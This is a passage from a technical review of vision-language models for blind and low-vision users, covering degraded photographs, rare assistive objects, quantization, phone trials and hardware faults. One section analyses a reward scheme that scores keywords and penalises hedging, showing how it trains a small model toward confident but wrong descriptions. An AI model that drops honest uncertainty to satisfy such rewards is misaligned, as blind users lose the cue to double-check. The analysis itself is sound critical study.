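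Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on the BLV users' pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the largest model to 22.8 points for one of the smallest. Those two models were also trained on different data, but larger models generally had smaller gaps. This is a concern for on-device assistants because they typically use small models.

The team then estimated how much each fault lowered accuracy when everything else stayed the same. Bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points on ORBIT and 8 on VizWiz, blur by 11 and 1, occlusion by 9 and 14, and rotation by 9 and 8. The results differ so much between the two collections that any single figure for the effect of a fault such as blur is unreliable. Bad framing seemed to improve accuracy on ORBIT, because its users began each video close to the object, where framing was poor but recognition was easy.

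### Objects that models seldom see

BLV users also photograph objects that rarely appear in training data, including white canes, braille displays and liquid level indicators, which beep when a cup is nearly full. Massiceti and colleagues tested how often CLIP picked the right name from 20 options for such objects and for everyday ones in ORBIT. When the object was alone in the picture, CLIP identified 58.9% of everyday objects, 41.8% of objects that assist BLV people and 36.5% of those that only BLV people use. When other items were also in the picture, the figures fell to 50.9%, 25.8% and 22.6%.

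A blind person seldom needs an app to identify a cane but may well use one to find it. In a small test of OWL-ViT, a CLIP-based model that locates a named object, the model found six of the ten everyday objects in every picture, but did so for only three of the ten assistive objects. When it was correct, its confidence was about a fifth as high for assistive objects as for everyday ones. An app that hid low-confidence detections would therefore tend to hide correct detections of assistive objects, such as canes, before those of everyday objects, such as keys.

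The most likely cause is that assistive objects are rare in training data. In the captions of three large training collections, they appeared 16 to 17 times less often than everyday objects, after adjusting for the number of names searched. CLIP versions with more training data did better on both kinds of object, but the gap between the two kinds stayed about the same. Collecting more web data may add many more pictures of everyday objects such as mugs but few of assistive objects such as braille displays.

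In this experiment, poor image quality generally did no more harm to accuracy on rare objects than on everyday ones. With other factors held constant, accuracy was 29 points lower for objects that only BLV people use. Occlusion lowered it by about 7 more points, compared with 9 for everyday objects. Only overexposure did extra damage to the rare objects. However, accuracy on the rare objects was already so low that it had less room to fall. The experiment covers rare objects and blind users' pictures, but not model compression.

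Giving CLIP five example pictures of each object raised its accuracy on objects shown alone to 86.2% for assistive objects and 88.3% for everyday ones. The method averages the examples' features and compares new pictures with that average, so the model needs no retraining. In cluttered scenes, a gap of almost 15 points remained, and the examples narrowed the gap much less for models with small training sets.

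Later generative models have similar blind spots. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) describe a model that called a liquid level indicator a measuring cup. They also asked eight openly available models to transcribe pictures of braille, and only Qwen2-VL showed any real ability. After training on braille, Llama 3.2 improved from about 9 to 86 on a 100-point measure of matching text. The model apparently had the capacity to read braille but lacked the training, and developers who know about such a gap can train for it. Finding the gaps is harder, because users might photograph an endless range of unusual things.

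### Four large models on product photographs

The most careful recent test concerns packaged products, for which a small mistake can matter. Garg and colleagues began with 23,431 VizWiz photographs and kept those that contained text and that most of the five workers who viewed them could describe. From these, they selected photographs with no appreciable fault and others in which at least four workers saw the same fault. Removing pictures without a single identifiable product left 1,859 photographs, 729 clean and 1,130 faulty. Sighted people could identify the product in every one, so a wrong caption can't be blamed on an unreadable photograph.

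The researchers recorded each product's type, brand and variety, searching online where necessary, and a second researcher checked every entry. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. Four researchers then judged all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written a caption or which faults workers had reported. They didn't use automatic scores because those reward similar wording, so a caption that called Coke Zero "Diet Coke" could score well. The judges accepted minor spelling mistakes but failed a caption if it left out a key detail or changed the meaning, for example by calling fried chicken grilled. Their agreement on a trial batch was high (0.859, where 1 is perfect).

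| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several faults | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All faulty photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

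The best model was almost never wrong on clean photographs but was wrong a quarter of the time on faulty ones, and the weaker models' accuracy fell far more. GPT-4.1 led Llama by 12 points on clean photographs and by 31 on faulty ones, so testing only on clean photographs would have missed most of the difference between them. Of the single faults, rotation reduced accuracy the least for three models and the most for Molmo.

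One blurred photograph showed a can of Great Value light red kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified it correctly, but Gemini described Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama a tomato soup and Molmo a turkey chili. These were silent failures, in which the models named plausible products and even invented details of the label. Another blurred photograph showed a box of Mucinex, a cough and cold medicine, rotated 90 degrees and with half of the "M" out of frame. All four models failed to identify it. Three of them succeeded with a second photograph that was still blurred and rotated but showed the whole "M". A tiny movement of the hand can therefore determine whether the answer is right, and the user may have no way of knowing that it was needed.

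To separate the effects of the faults, Garg and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct caption. Blur cut the odds by 88.3%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. Accuracy fell less sharply than the odds. For GPT-4.1 on a clean photograph of a plain package, the fitted odds are about 38 to 1, or 97% correct, and blur reduces them to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If blur and bad framing acted independently on the odds, GPT-4.1 would be right only 41% of the time when both were present. The regression estimates 70%, perhaps because the first fault already hides much of what the second would have hidden.

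Packaging mattered less than might be expected. Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, cut the odds of a correct caption by 43.5%, perhaps because models relied on irrelevant words. Molmo, for instance, labeled a carton of O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic. When the photograph was badly framed, however, a text panel tended to help, probably because it offered clues when the logo was cut off. Rounded labels on cans and bottles had no significant effect, even though the paper's introduction lists them among the causes of poor performance. This does not show that round packages are easy for users, because the researchers excluded any photograph in which they could not verify the product, which may have removed many cans with the name turned away. They also tested whether a model could name the product, which is a different task from reading the instructions around a medicine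 bottle.

None of these models would fit on a phone. Even with 4-bit weights, Llama 90B needs about 45 gigabytes. The test therefore shows how hard the photographs are, but little about how many errors compression adds. Garg and colleagues ran Llama and Molmo with 4-bit weights, but did not run the full-precision versions for comparison. Smaller versions with 11 and 7 billion weights, run at 16 bits, did worse than the large quantized ones. In Erol's comparison, too, a large quantized model answered more questions correctly than a small unquantized one. The products were mostly American brands, so the test covers bad photographs much better than rare content.

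### Small and quantized models

VizWiz's questions provide direct evidence about models small enough for phones, though the scoring is less careful. In *@BENCH*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues built a model with 62 million weights for several assistive tasks. It answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, against 68.0% for a model with 700 million weights and 67.5% for one with 3 billion. Larger models did not always score higher. Three versions of another model, Unified-IO, all did worse than the 62-million-weight model, scoring 42.4% with 71 million weights, 45.8% with 241 million and 47.7% with 776 million. The models were trained differently, which may account for more of the spread than size does.

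Training on VizWiz has a large effect on VizWiz scores. In tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, PaliGemma scored 75.6% and MiniCPM-V 2.6 scored 72.2%, while seven other open models, which had not been trained on VizWiz questions as these two had, scored between 40% and 65%. When the team translated the questions into 34 other languages, PaliGemma's score fell to 16.9% and MiniCPM-V's to 30.7%, partly because the models often replied in English. A maker who quotes a high VizWiz score should also say whether the model was trained on the collection, because the model may do worse on other users' photographs and questions.

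*Rethinking Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision-Language Models* (Kang, Park and colleagues, November 2026) has the newest results on quantization. It compares four existing methods with a new one that spreads outliers across small blocks of values and gives each group of values its own rounding step. The scores below are percentages for VizWiz questions.

| Model | Original, 16-bit | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations: existing methods | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations: new method | 4-bit weights and activations: new method |
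|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.3 | 64.6 to 68.9 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 66.1 | 49.1 to 58.2 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.1 | 51.3 to 55.4 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.2 | 68.3 to 69.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 |

With 4-bit activations, the existing methods scored close to zero on every model, largely because of outliers, while the new method lost at most 3.3 points. These results suggest that 4-bit compression need not do much harm on blind people's photographs, but a poor choice of method can make a model useless.

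Compression did not consistently lower scores more on these photographs than on other material. With 8-bit activations and the existing methods, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 93% to 99% of its VizWiz score and 91% to 94% of its average score over eight tasks. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 kept somewhat less of its VizWiz score than of its average score, and InternVL3.5 kept about the same share of both. The older Qwen2-VL's sharp drop on blind users' photographs in an earlier experiment therefore looks specific to that model.

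VizWiz scores can hide changes in a model's behavior after compression. According to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026), 32% of the validation questions are unanswerable, often because the photograph does not show what the user asked about. A model gets credit for labeling these questions unanswerable, so if compression made it give up more often, gains on them could offset losses on the answerable ones.

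The published averages also do not separate blurred photographs from clear ones, or common objects from rare ones. No published test appears to compare a phone-sized model with its own compressed version for each type of fault, or to repeat the product test on models newer than GPT-4.1. *VIABench* (2026) uses videos collected from blind people, which are closer than photographs to what a wearable camera records while its user is walking.

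## Trials of small models on phones and wearables

A model that reads blurred labels well on a server may still be too large or too slow for a phone. Three teams have recently tried to run small VLMs on phones for BLV users, and all ran into memory or speed limits. None of the teams included blind participants or set out to test rare inputs, although one found a serious gap where its training data had few examples. Results on wearables are more encouraging, partly because these systems detect objects and obstacles, which takes much less computation than writing descriptions.

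### SmolVLM2 at 32 and 8 bits

Baghel and colleagues tested two versions of SmolVLM2, one with 500 million weights and one with 2.2 billion. The larger version was too slow to be practical on a cheap phone, the Vivo Y27.

| SmolVLM2, 500 million weights | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for one run | 33.6 s | 29.9 s |
| Wait before the first word | 17.1 s | 18.8 s |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | 6.4 | 13.6 |
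| Length of the output in tokens | 68 | 111 |
| Peak memory | 1.14 GB | 0.76 GB |

Quantization cut peak memory by a third and doubled the speed of text generation, but the whole run was only 11% shorter because the wait before the first word did not improve and the 8-bit version wrote a longer answer. Baghel and colleagues state that the extra length made the 8-bit version slower overall, but they measured a shorter run.

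These times also exclude image input. Baghel and colleagues give 60 to 83 seconds for the small model in their conclusion. Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small yet Assistive* that the 29.9 seconds covered only text input and that the longer times included images.

The difference in length shows that rounding changed the model's descriptions, but not whether it made them worse, because the team compared scores between model sizes, not between levels of precision. A language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 10 against references written by a larger VLM. For accuracy, the smaller of the two tested models scored 3.0 on indoor videos and 3.1 on outdoor ones, and the larger of the two scored 3.5 and 3.4. Both did worst on actions and events, perhaps because they received only three or four still frames from each video. The scores measure agreement with the reference descriptions,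 which may be wrong. The trial therefore gives good evidence on memory and speed but none on how compression affects errors.

### Memory crashes and a switch to the cloud

In *VisionAssist*, Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera (2026) present an open-source app that finds objects, describes scenes and reads text aloud. They first tried four on-device models. Qwen2-VL did not run stably on their mobile platform, and Florence needed more memory and computation than the device could supply. LLaVA answered once or twice, then used up the device's 8 gigabytes of memory and crashed. Moondream, the most compact, repeatedly returned "I couldn't identify the image."

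LLaVA fitted into memory well enough to answer a first question, so developers who tested it with only one photograph would have missed the later crashes. Memory use can build up over several requests, and other apps need some of the same memory. A crash is easier to notice than a wrong description, but a blind user who hears nothing may not know whether the app has failed or is still working, especially if a normal answer takes half a minute.

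Moondream's reply resembles abstention, which means declining to answer when confidence is too low. Abstention is useful only if the model declines the hard pictures and answers the easy ones. Repeated identical refusals may instead indicate a fault in how the app passed images to the model.

The team finally chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cloud model, which answered in two to four seconds over Wi-Fi, though the delay grew with sustained use. It located household objects correctly in 42 of 50 photographs and read the text in nine of ten. Most failures to recognize an object occurred in clutter or poor light. All 50 photographs contained the requested object, so the test could not measure how often the app would report finding an object that was absent.

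This account of one team's difficulties is useful, but it is weak evidence about on-device models in general. Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera do not report which versions of the models they used, how far they compressed them or how many times they tried. Choudhary's team later ran a much smaller VLM on another phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, and it processed 21 pictures without crashing.

### How Smol-VL-BLV learned to describe scenes

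Choudhary and colleagues trained the same 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2 to give directions, distances and warnings. Their model, Smol-VL-BLV, is the best documented of the three attempts.

The first stage was distillation. Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, wrote captions for 9,646 videos, most of which show everyday activities in homes. Gemma was instructed to mention hazards first, give a position and distance for objects, and write no more than four sentences. The small model then learned to reproduce the text of these captions, not Gemma's probabilities. Gemma estimated the distances from the video, so the small model learned to imitate guesses that nobody had checked with a sensor.

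The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each picture, Smol-VL-BLV wrote four descriptions, and a program scored them with fixed rules:

| What the program looked for | Points |
|---|---|
| "CAUTION" in both the teacher's caption and the model's | +0.40 |
| "CAUTION" only in the teacher's caption | −0.30 |
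| "CAUTION" only in the model's caption | −0.10 |
| Left, right, center, ahead or behind | +0.08 per word, up to 0.24 |
| At least one matching distance in meters | +0.20 |
| Two to four sentences | +0.16 |
| More than six sentences | −0.10 |
| A first sentence that names the kind of place | +0.10 |
| A hedging phrase such as "appears to be" or "I cannot" | −0.20 |

Training then compared each score R with the average μ of the four and divided by their standard deviation σ:

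adjusted score = (R − μ)/σ

Descriptions with a positive adjusted score became more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Some of these rules make sense for safety, such as penalizing a missed warning more than a false one. But the program checked for words without checking them against the picture. "CAUTION" earned the full 0.40 even if the teacher's warning was about a step and the model's was about a chair. "Left" and "right" earned the same score, whichever side the object was on.

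Suppose the teacher's caption warns of a chair two meters ahead on the left, and one of the model's four descriptions reads, "A hallway with white walls. CAUTION: a chair is 2 meters ahead on the right." That description scores 1.02: 0.40 for the warning, 0.16 for two direction words, 0.20 for the distance, 0.16 for its length and 0.10 for naming the hallway. The other three put the chair on the correct side but call it "what appears to be a chair", so each scores 0.82. Because the average is 0.87, training would make the confident but wrong description more likely and the three cautious, correct ones less likely.

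Choudhary and colleagues list the rule against hedging under "hallucination", the usual term for content that a model invents. The rule had some justification, since professional guidelines for describing images to blind people ask for observable facts, and the original model used "appears to be" in empty remarks, such as saying that a room appeared to be cozy. But removing a hedge does not make a guess correct, and BLV users lose the signal to check. In one published example, the original model mentioned an item that was "possibly a dreamcatcher", and the trained model called it a dreamcatcher. The rule also penalized "I cannot", which is how a model might begin to say that a picture is too dark to describe.

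The teacher's captions also tended to be plain statements, so the penalty is probably not the only reason the hedges disappeared. The team did not measure whether the original model hedged more often when it was wrong, so we don't know how much useful information was lost.

After reinforcement learning, the team made three training passes over 50 selected captions. This last stage was meant to restore general descriptive quality, but it had a much larger effect on how the model wrote about space.

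### What the coverage figures measure

Choudhary and colleagues evaluated each stage by counting keywords in the descriptions of 458 samples. They also used a language model to grade accuracy from 1 to 10. Accuracy here covers positions, distances and spatial relationships.

| Measure | Original | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions obstacles | 77% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
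| Mentions directions | 29% | 51% | 88% | 100% |
| Mentions distances | 45% | 20% | 22% | 100% |
| Mentions moving hazards | 16% | 21% | 17% | 66% |
| Mentions step changes | 4% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Accuracy grade (1 to 10) | 1.09 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 2.42 |

The most important result in the trial is that descriptions scored 100% for mentioning distances but 2.42 for accuracy. A description can count as full coverage even if it puts every object in the wrong place. Choudhary and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the gains in navigational content, and the figures support this for directions. But mentions of distance hardly changed until the model was trained on the final 50 captions, when they jumped from 22% to 100%. Fifty examples are enough to teach a model a sentence pattern, but very few for teaching it to judge distance from a picture.

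The distances in the published samples also seem to follow a pattern. In a bedroom, the model places a television, a door and a wall each about one meter away, and in a kitchen it gives the same distance for the counter, the stove and a cabinet. Almost all the other distances in the four sample scenes are also one meter, with a few of half a meter or two meters. Furniture in a small room may well be that close, but without measured distances, nobody can tell whether the estimates are good or the model gives one meter by default. A blind user would find it even harder to tell, because "approximately 1 meter" sounds like a measurement.

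The accuracy grade also needs caution. The grader, Qwen2.5-32B, works with text and had no access to the scenes, so a low grade may partly reflect disagreement with a wrong caption. Grades also depend heavily on the set-up. The original small model got about 3 for accuracy in Baghel's study and 1.09 here, with a different grader and different references. A grade of 2.42 on the team's own measure gives little support for relying on the positions and distances, but it doesn't mean that 24% of statements were true.

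Twenty sighted people rated five demonstration videos much more favorably, giving 4.5 out of 5 for spatial precision, 4.0 for trustworthiness and 3.5 for the accuracy of warnings. But the spatial criterion measured whether directions and distances were present, much as the keyword count did. Sighted raters can also see the obstacle for themselves, so their trust is weak evidence of how safely a blind person could act on the description.

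The training improved scores on tests with known answers. The score for reading text in images rose from 32.5% to 65.5%, and accuracy on questions about such text rose from 37.8% to 54.5%. Part of the improvement may come from better answer formatting, since before this training the model with 2.2 billion weights did worse than the one with 500 million, which would be odd if the tests measured only reading ability. Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 3 billion weights, scored 88.6% and 81.1% on the same tests.

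### Steps, moving hazards and rare examples

The final model mentioned a change of level, such as a stair or a curb, in 5% of cases, barely more than the 4% before any training. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the source videos, in which stairs, curbs and moving hazards are comparatively rare. The three phone trials provide no other direct evidence on rare content. Missing a step can cause a fall, which is more serious than the short delay that missing a cabinet usually causes.

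Choudhary and colleagues do not report how many of the 458 samples contained a step, so the figure cannot be read as a miss rate. If only 5% did, the model might have mentioned every one, and if 30% did, it missed at least five in six. The 66% for moving hazards is just as hard to interpret, since it could include false warnings. The team nevertheless treats both figures as gaps in detection and says the system is not yet reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely with it on their own. It plans to collect more examples, add a reward for mentioning steps and check separately for wrong directions and invented distances.

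More training examples could well help. Zandi and colleagues cite a cane, built by Mungdee and colleagues, that has a second camera tilted toward the ground. Its small detector learned to recognize eight kinds of surface, including holes and uneven flooring, and reached an average precision of 0.92 (1 is perfect) for changes of surface. A small model can evidently learn such hazards when its makers collect pictures of them and point a camera at the ground, but this approach does not address hazards the makers did not think to include.

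Compression could have made the gap worse, but the trial can't show whether it did. The team stored most of the language part's weights in 4 bits, using unevenly spaced values that are closest together where weights are most common. To decide which weights needed the most precision, they ran 500 training captions through the model and recorded which parts were most active. Weights that matter mainly for stairs would have had little influence on that choice if stairs were rare in the captions. The team used 5 bits for the layers that control which parts of the input the model attends to, because uniform 4-bit storage had weakened its handling of positions. They kept the vision part at 16 bits.

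The files take 442 megabytes in total, 191 for the vision part and 251 for the language part, which took 783 megabytes at 16 bits. The timing figures are for the compressed model, but Choudhary and colleagues published no quality scores for it, so its accuracy after compression is unknown. Their comparison of phone versions lists "same weights" in place of a score, although rounding changes the weights.

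### What a 27-second delay means

On a Samsung Galaxy A55, a mid-range phone, Smol-VL-BLV took an average of 27.1 seconds per picture and used about 780 megabytes of memory at its peak. A person walking at a typical 1.4 meters per second covers about 38 meters in that time, or 19 meters at half that speed. If the picture showed a chair one meter ahead, a user who kept walking would have passed it long before the description was ready.

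| System | Where the model ran | Delay per picture | Distance walked at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, 500 million weights | Vivo Y27 phone | 60–83 s | 84–116 m |
| Smol-VL-BLV | Galaxy A55 phone | 27.1 s | 38 m |
| Smol-VL-BLV | Apple Mac | 2.4 s | 3.4 m |
| Smol-VL-BLV | Server graphics processor | 1.7 s | 2.4 m |
| VisionAssist with Gemini | Cloud, over Wi-Fi | 2–4 s | 3–6 m |

The server figure for Smol-VL-BLV excludes the time needed to send a picture over a network. The same compressed model ran about 16 times faster on the server than on the phone, so its size alone does not explain the delay. The phone was slow mainly because the team had to run everything on its general-purpose processor. The A55 also has a processor designed for neural networks, but the team could not use it. One software route did not support the model, another supported only a different brand of chip,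 and Samsung's own tools required a confidentiality agreement that the team could not complete in time. The team could not use the phone's graphics processor either, because the app running the model had no access to the graphics driver.

A phone maker with full access to its own chips could probably do much better. How much better is unclear, because a server processor has far more power and cooling than a phone, and nobody has run this model on the A55's accelerator.

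The phone spent 25.1 seconds processing the picture and the instructions before producing the first word, then 1.4 seconds writing the description. The advertised speed of 39 tokens per second applies only to the writing, so it is a poor guide to the total wait. Using fewer tokens per picture or shorter instructions would reduce the wait more than writing faster would. The phone also slowed down from heat on two of the 21 pictures.

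Detectors that recognize a fixed list of objects are much faster than models like Smol-VL-BLV. Zandi and colleagues cite one by Leong and colleagues that takes 85 milliseconds per picture on a Raspberry Pi computer. A person walks about 12 centimeters in that time. Another detector, Obs-tackle, runs on an ordinary phone and had an average precision of 92.3% outdoors by day, but did worse in low light, rain and motion blur. With current phone software, a detector can warn someone who is walking, while a model like Smol-VL-BLV suits someone who has stopped and can wait.

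### Local and cloud models for finding things

Two trials of wearables compared local detection with a general-purpose cloud model. In *Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses*, Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues (2026) asked five people to reach for particular objects among others, such as a red bottle or an empty chair. The researchers' glasses find an object the user names aloud, then play stereo tones that indicate how far to turn and whether to aim higher or lower. Participants took an average of 53 seconds with these glasses and 126 seconds with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, whose built-in assistant describes the scene in words. The difference was statistically significant.

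Part of the difference came from false directions. Zandi and colleagues report that the cloud model once sent a participant to the wrong side of the room for about four minutes. With five participants, one such trial can raise the average considerably, but it also shows how long a confident spatial error can mislead someone who cannot see that it is wrong.

The participants were sighted people wearing blindfolds, although Singh and colleagues also demonstrated the glasses with one blind person in a grocery store. Blind people usually have more practice in searching by sound and touch, so their times could differ. The term "local" is also loose, since the software can process video on the glasses or on a connected phone or computer. Most importantly, the two systems used different models and guided the user differently. Continuous tones let a person correct each movement immediately, and a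 cloud detector with a fast connection might have done as well with the same tones.

*Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* (Pittet, Villar Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, in which 13 blind and low-vision people used NOA, a vest with three cameras, to find a person in a room. One version used a local detection model and gave a direction and distance, followed by a guiding sound. The other used Gemini in the cloud and gave only a spoken description. Participants succeeded in about 31 of 39 attempts (79%) with the local version and about 24 of 39 (62%) with the cloud version. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and search times were similar. All 13 participants preferred the local version and rated it clearer and more precise.

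This is better evidence about BLV users than the trial with blindfolds, but it has the same flaw, since only the local version had the guiding sound. One of the study's authors also works for the company that makes NOA. Neither trial tested compression or rare objects. Together they suggest that precise, continuous guidance works better than a description for reaching a target, wherever the model runs. One participant in Pittet's study thought the cloud version's richer language might be more useful for describing a scene.

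The same 13 people also walked an indoor course with boxes on the floor and foam rolls at waist and head height. They bumped into obstacles 1.6 times on average with a cane and NOA's local obstacle warnings, compared with 2.9 times with the cane alone, but they walked more slowly with NOA. Pittet and colleagues report that some participants received warnings too late or not at all. The study did not determine whether the cameras, the software or the rules for choosing which obstacles to announce were responsible.

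## Fault tests and reports of camera, chip and system faults

The cause of a late or missing obstacle warning can lie anywhere between the camera lens and the loudspeaker. Even a model that works correctly can give wrong answers if the camera keeps sending it an old picture, a memory fault alters its weights, or a system update changes how the phone does the arithmetic. Engineers study accidental faults like these by causing them on purpose, mostly in robots, cars and chips meant for satellites. Several of the chip tests use compressed models, and a camera fault is one kind of unusual input, but none of the tests includes blind or low-vision users or compares rare objects with common ones. The only evidence from phones is a laboratory comparison from 2020 and a few reports from developers.

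### From the lens to the answer

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults in car cameras, LiDAR and radar by cause. The first four rows below follow its catalog of camera faults, and the others come from tests and reports on robots, chips and software.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Dirt, condensation, a crack | Haze, dark patches or streaks |
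| Stabilization and focus | Failed vibration reduction, overheating | Blur |
| Sensor | Dead pixels, dust, banding | Fixed dots or spots, stripes |
| Image processing | Faulty color reconstruction | Wrong colors |
| Delivery of frames | A sensor or communication failure | A black picture, or the same old one repeated |
| Memory | A flipped bit | A changed weight |
| Arithmetic | A flipped bit in a running total | A wrong intermediate value |
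| System software | A faulty routine for one type of chip | Wrong values throughout, or a crash |

Some camera faults are temporary, which makes them harder to diagnose. A dead pixel is permanent, but condensation clears as the lens warms and may be gone by the time anyone checks. Phone lenses also pick up fingerprints and pocket lint, which car cameras do not, and a user who cannot see a smear may not know to wipe it off.

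Possenti and colleagues released software that adds 41 kinds of camera fault, at four levels of severity, to driving footage. Their catalog is a useful list of faults to test, but they show only examples of the altered pictures and do not measure how many mistakes each fault causes.

Cars often combine several sensors so that one can make up for another. Possenti and colleagues point out that this can hide the fact that a sensor has degraded. Similarly, a phone that measures distance with LiDAR could keep warning its user about furniture while a smeared camera lens keeps it from reading signs correctly.

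### A frozen picture and a black one

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of black and frozen camera images on robot arms. The models that control these arms turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One camera showed the whole scene and another sat on the robot's wrist. A real robot controlled by the model π0.5 had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials for each fault. The team also tested π0.5 and a second model, GR00T, in simulation.

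| Fault from the start of the task | Real robot, successes | Simulated π0.5 | Simulated GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Scene camera black | 9 of 10 | 23.3% | 44.7% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5 of 10 | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 0 of 10 | 21.3% | 8.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0 of 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With only ten trials, a gap as large as 9 against 5 would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the two faults were equally harmful. The simulations make the difference much more convincing, since freezing lowered success more than blackout did for both cameras and both models.

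A black picture removes information without adding anything false. The robot still had its other camera and its joint-position sensors. Those sensors mattered a lot, because a version of the model trained without them failed all ten real trials whether the scene camera's picture was black or frozen.

When a camera freezes, the model keeps acting on a believable but outdated picture. When the wrist camera froze in simulation, the robot at first moved in almost the same direction as in normal trials, with a similarity of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. By steps 50 to 79, the similarity had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07. With π0.5, the robot displaced other objects in 42.7% of trials when the wrist camera's picture froze, compared with 5.3% when it was black.

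However, when the wrist camera failed after the robot had gripped the object, the two models dropped it more often with a black picture (4.0% and 6.7% of trials) than with a frozen one (2.0% and 4.0%).

An obstacle detector could mislead its user if its camera froze. Two seconds after the picture freezes, someone walking at 1.4 meters per second is 2.8 meters further on, but the detector still reports the clear pavement where they were. The report is accurate for that earlier spot, so it doesn't sound wrong. Software can recognize a black picture much more easily than a frozen one.

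Robots and cars are only analogies for these assistants, though. The robot carried out every command, while a person can stop, feel ahead with a cane or notice that the assistant keeps repeating the same sentence. An assistant with a single camera has no second view, so a black image may leave it unable to give a useful description.

### Flipped bits in memory

Radiation or an electrical disturbance can change a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Suppose a model stores its weights in 8 bits with a step of 0.01, so that a weight of 0.03 is stored as the integer 3, or 00000011. Flipping the leading bit, which counts as −128, turns the 3 into −125 and the weight into −1.25. Flipping the last bit turns the 3 into 2 and the weight into 0.02, a change that would rarely matter.

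The damage can be much greater in 16-bit floating point, which stores a number as a fraction and a power of two. In this format, 0.03 is about 1.92 × 2⁻⁶. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent adds 16 to the exponent, which gives 1.92 × 2¹⁰, or about 1,966. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps, here 1.28, so quantization makes a model safer in this one respect.

Changing a weight does not necessarily change a network's answer. Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured how many bit flips small networks tolerate. They ran three networks, with between 840 and 3,744 weights, on a microcontroller to sort satellite images into six kinds of land cover. The test software flipped one random bit in one layer and ran all the images again. If every answer matched the fault-free run, it kept that flip and added another. Once any answer changed, it restored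 the weights and started again, until each layer had produced 100 changed answers.

Flips in the first layer were the most likely to change an answer, probably because every later layer depends on its output. Flipping the sign bit, which does so much damage in the worked example, caused few silent errors. In the 8-bit models, it mostly crashed the program, and the silent errors came mainly from low-order bits. Guimarães and colleagues do not explain why a changed weight would cause a crash. Since −125 is as valid a weight as 3, the result may be specific to their software. They describe such crashes as safe because they can be detected, but a blind pedestrian may take a crashed obstacle detector's silence to mean that the way is clear.

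The 4-bit models tolerated fewer flips when two weights shared a byte than when each had its own, because separate bytes contain unused bits where most flips do no silent harm. But a model whose weights share bytes takes up half the space, so it would receive about half as many random flips, which would offset part of the difference.

### Flipped bits in arithmetic

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulated faults inside an accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. The accelerator multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in a 32-bit register called the accumulator. It then divides the total by a power of two, rounds the result and clips it to the 8-bit range.

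Suppose the total is 500 and the chip divides it by 32. The result is 15.6, which rounds to 16. If a fault adds 8 to the total, the result is 15.9, which also rounds to 16, so the fault doesn't change the output. If a fault flips a high bit and adds 1,048,576, the result is far out of range, so the chip clips it to 127 and passes that large, incorrect value to the next layer.

The team injected one fault at a time, at a random moment, and checked whether the network's answer changed. The last column gives the worst case for the accumulator.

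| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Accumulator faults that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 96.9% | Up to about 25% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.6% | Up to about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small color photographs | 70.8% | Up to 30% |

Faults in the 8-bit registers rarely changed an answer. But storing weights in 8 bits does not protect the whole calculation, because the totals still need 32 bits.

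Jonckers and colleagues attribute the low figure for LeNet on digits to spare capacity in the network, and the high figure on photographs to lower accuracy, which leaves a smaller margin between competing answers. If they are right, chip faults, like rounding errors, should do more harm when the picture shows a blurred label or an unfamiliar object. This is a guess, because they did not compare easy and difficult pictures.

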